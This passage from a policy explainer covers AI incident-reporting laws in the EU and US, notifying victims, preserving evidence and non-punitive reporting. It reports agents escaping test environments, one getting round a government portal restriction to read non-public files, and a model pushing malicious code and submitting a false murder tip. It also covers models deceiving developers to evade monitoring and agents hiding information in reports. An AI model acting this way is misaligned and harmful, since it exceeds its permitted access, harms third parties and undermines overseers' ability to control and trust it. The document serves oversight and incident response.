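An operator that rents a model usually can't tell whether training penalised the model's reasoning, but it can ask the developer and record the answer with the model's version number. It should also check whether its software stores the reasoning itself, because some services return only a summary. Investigators should rely on tool calls and logs kept by outside parties to establish what the agent did, and use the reasoning to explain those records.

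### Which laws require a report?

Most of the new reporting laws apply to developers. The table lists the main rules in the European Union and the United States. The federal entry comes from *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system causes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | National market surveillance authority | 15 days after the provider learns of it; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 2 August 2026, with the main high-risk rules postponed |
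| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | The underlying duty since 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
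| New York, RAISE Act as amended | A similar list to California's | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | 1 January 2027 |
| US federal disclosure process | Incidents involving a developer's models | Federal officials | "Immediately" | Announced in October 2026, with the procedure still to be designed |

Article 73 has applied since August 2026. However, the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed both the requirements for high-risk systems and the rules for deciding which systems count as high-risk, so it is unclear how much Article 73 requires in the meantime. A company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will usually report to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority.

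The code of practice is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and they can show that they comply by following the code. Developers who follow the code send updates at least every four weeks after the first report until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

California's list has four entries. Two cover deaths or injuries caused by unauthorised access to a model's weights or by loss of control of a model. Another covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which in this law means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The last covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and reveals a materially greater catastrophic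 risk.

The federal process began with the visa forms that Anthropic's agents had submitted. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded that developers "must immediately disclose" incidents and move quickly to remedy any harm, according to Hoefer. A few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a way for developers to do so. It isn't clear what would happen to a developer that did not disclose an incident, because the task force's statement is not a statute.

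A company that only uses agents will rarely have to file any of these reports. If it uses a high-risk system in the EU, it will have to report a serious incident immediately to the system's provider, and then to the authorities. Older laws may matter more to it. Under the GDPR, for example, a company usually has 72 hours to tell its data protection authority about a breach of personal data, whether the cause was a hacker or its own agent.

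Article 73 can also conflict with a playbook. Until it has informed the authorities, a provider investigating an incident may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the cause. Pausing an agent should normally be allowed, but wiping its memory might not be. The playbook should therefore require responders to copy the agent and its memory, and notify the authority, before they make any permanent repair. The first report can be incomplete, which makes a short deadline much easier to meet.

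### What a trigger based on harm misses

Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a compromise does not trigger Article 73 unless it causes harm. If an attacker planted instructions in a hospital agent's memory, the provider would have nothing to report under that article until a patient suffered serious harm or another listed consequence followed. By then, the same agent might be compromised at other hospitals.

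Incidents from the summer of 2026 show how much can fall outside such rules. When Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, a volunteer refused the code and no known damage followed, so a rule based on harm would not have required a report. The attack on Hugging Face was far more serious, but nobody died or was injured. It seems to fit the code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches. In California it could count only under the entry on deception, and lawyers could dispute whether a hacking test is an exception and whether the catastrophic risk had materially increased.

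Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that federal incident definitions don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to the Technology Policy Institute's summary of their responses. Those definitions were largely written for events in which someone lacks lawful authority, whereas the payment agent had a valid account.

The US definition of a control incident avoids both problems because it requires neither harm to an outsider nor an intruder. The same guidance covers near-misses, which can reveal a weak safeguard before it fails. Suppose a network block stops 95% of agents' attempts to leave their environment. If the operator records only successful escapes, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that it will have recorded nothing after 20 attempts. Recording every attempt would alert it to the problem at the first one.

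The objection to reporting near-misses is that there are too many of them. According to Johnson, many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments may have occurred in the summer of 2026. If every blocked connection led to a full report, officials couldn't read them all and engineers would spend their time writing them. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the administrative burden could itself cause failures.

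A workable rule would separate urgent warnings from routine reports. A near-miss that exposes a flaw in widely used software, like the one in OpenAI's package store, needs an urgent warning because other companies may have the same flaw. Other near-misses can go into a monthly summary that gives the type of agent, the action it attempted, the safeguard that stopped it and whether any other safeguard remained. That would be enough to show which safeguards often come close to failing.

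### Telling the victims

Under all five rules in the table, reports go to governments, and none of the rules requires a developer to notify an organisation harmed by its agent. Practice 8 of the October guidance, "Coordinate with Affected Parties", is meant to cover such notification, but like the other nine practices it is voluntary. Parnes is therefore right that victims are exposed, although the complaint applies at least as strongly to the laws as to the guidance.

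Some victims have waited a long time to be told about an incident. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines got round a restriction on an Australian government portal and read non-public files. Goli reports that Services Australia, the agency concerned, heard about it on 10 September, 84 days later.

Slow detection, by contrast, caused nearly all of the delay in the case of the false murder tip. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that its model had submitted the tip, and told the Philadelphia police in early October. According to Hoefer, the police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip. A law requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have saved a few days at most, while a weekly search for forms submitted to live websites could have saved two months.

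The operator's delay also holds up any notices the victim must send. If an agent copies customers' data from another company, that company may have to notify a regulator and the customers, but it can't until it knows about the breach. In the meantime, it may also keep using passwords that the agent has copied.

The operator should therefore contact the victim as soon as it has good reason to think its agent was responsible, without waiting to establish why. A useful first notice would contain:

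- the times of the agent's first and last known access, in UTC
- the network addresses and accounts it used, so that the victim can search its own logs
- the data it read, changed or copied, and where any copies are now
- the passwords and keys the victim needs to replace
- whether the agent has stopped, and how the operator knows
- the name and telephone number of a person who can answer questions at any hour

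The operator should send this notice through a contact the victim already trusts, such as a published security address. A message from a stranger asking a company to replace its passwords looks very much like fraud. If the operator can't identify the victim, the company that hosts the affected server can often pass the notice on.

Victims usually also need part of the trajectory. The operator may object, sometimes correctly, that it contains trade secrets or other people's data. The operator can remove those parts and still provide a record of every action taken on the victim's systems, with the digests that let an independent expert check that nothing else is missing. Companies whose agents deal with each other can agree on this in advance. A victim with no contract may have to go to court, and by then the log may have expired.

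### Evidence, government and the public

Under practice 5, organisations collect, keep and analyse evidence. Hoefer reports that the guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did, a root-cause analysis and an after-action report. This is considerably more than most of the laws require in a first notification. Logging has to begin before the incident, because nobody can reconstruct context that the software didn't save.

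Johnson reports that critics think Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few small organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, to analyse incidents, and ask why the companies don't use established incident response firms. Those firms know how to handle evidence that may end up in court, while METR and Redwood have more experience of reading agents' reasoning. A joint team seems best for a serious case, but the choice of investigators matters less than who decides what they can examine. OpenAI decided this in the Hugging Face case, so a security firm working under the same terms could not have examined more than METR and Redwood did.

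Practice 9 is to notify the government. The guidance provides channels for sharing information about incidents and near-misses with NIST, NSA and CISA. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority about an event that meets set criteria. Information sharing is a continuous exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society to learn from each other and prevent incidents. A company that confuses the two may share very little because its lawyers handle every exchange, or miss a legal deadline because it treated a required report as informal sharing.

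Practice 10 is to share information publicly, so that people who have never dealt with the company can learn from its mistakes. Hoefer expects evaluators to use public reports to design tests, insurers to judge which controls reduce risk, and courts to tell foreseeable failures from new ones. For example, once a company has published a report of an incident in which its agents communicated through a package store, other operators will find it harder to argue that they couldn't have foreseen a similar one.

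Reports also create risks. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attacker who breaks into a system because the law will then force its owner to disclose confidential details. They also warn that an agent that helps write or analyse reports could leak information or hide it in the text. An operator should keep the full evidence private, publish only what others need, and have a person compare the public version with the evidence. The operator should also hold back details of a flaw until the people affected have had time to fix it.

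### Could reporting work without punishment?

A candid report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers already knew. Hoefer notes that this information is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to somebody trying to prevent the next incident. This gives companies a reason to write as little as possible, and their employees a reason not to investigate too closely.

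US aviation has dealt with this problem since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report their own mistakes. NASA runs the system so that the reports don't go to the regulator, and it removes names before sharing anything. If the regulator learns of a violation another way, it generally won't penalise somebody who filed a report within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

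Pustozerova and colleagues suggest the European version, an EU regulation of 2014, as a model for Article 73. It requires reports of some events and provides a voluntary channel for others. It also requires that identifying details be removed, and follows the principle of "just culture", under which employees aren't punished for honest mistakes but are for gross negligence and wilful violations. The regulation is good evidence that a duty to report can coexist with fair treatment of those who report.

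Anonymity is one of two features of aviation reporting that will be hard to copy. Tens of thousands of aviation reports arrive each year, so a report of a missed altitude could come from almost anybody. But only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so a description of the test or the agents will often identify the company. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest replacing narrative text with broad categories, each with enough reports to hide any single one. With so few companies, the categories might have to be so broad that readers would learn little from them.

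The other is who receives the protection. Just culture mainly shields individual employees, and an airline still has to compensate passengers after a crash. If governments gave AI companies immunity in exchange for a report, a company could run careless tests, report the results promptly and leave its victims to cover their own losses. It would be better to protect engineers who report honest mistakes, reduce or waive fines for companies that report early, and leave victims' claims untouched. Regulators could also agree not to fine a company solely on the basis of a near-miss report.

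This would not remove the fear of lawsuits, but it could work reasonably well for near-misses, which usually have no victim to sue. Hoefer mentions that GovAI, an AI governance research group, also recommends extending reporting to near-misses and finding ways to encourage early, candid reports.

A company can adopt much of this without waiting for a law. In June 2026 somebody at OpenAI advised that the ExploitGym run could continue. If the next person in that position expects to lose their job over a wrong decision, they may not write down why they made it. The after-action report should therefore record what the person on duty could see, what the procedure required and how long they had. The company should also state in its playbook, before an incident, that it will discipline only people who hide evidence or knowingly break a rule.
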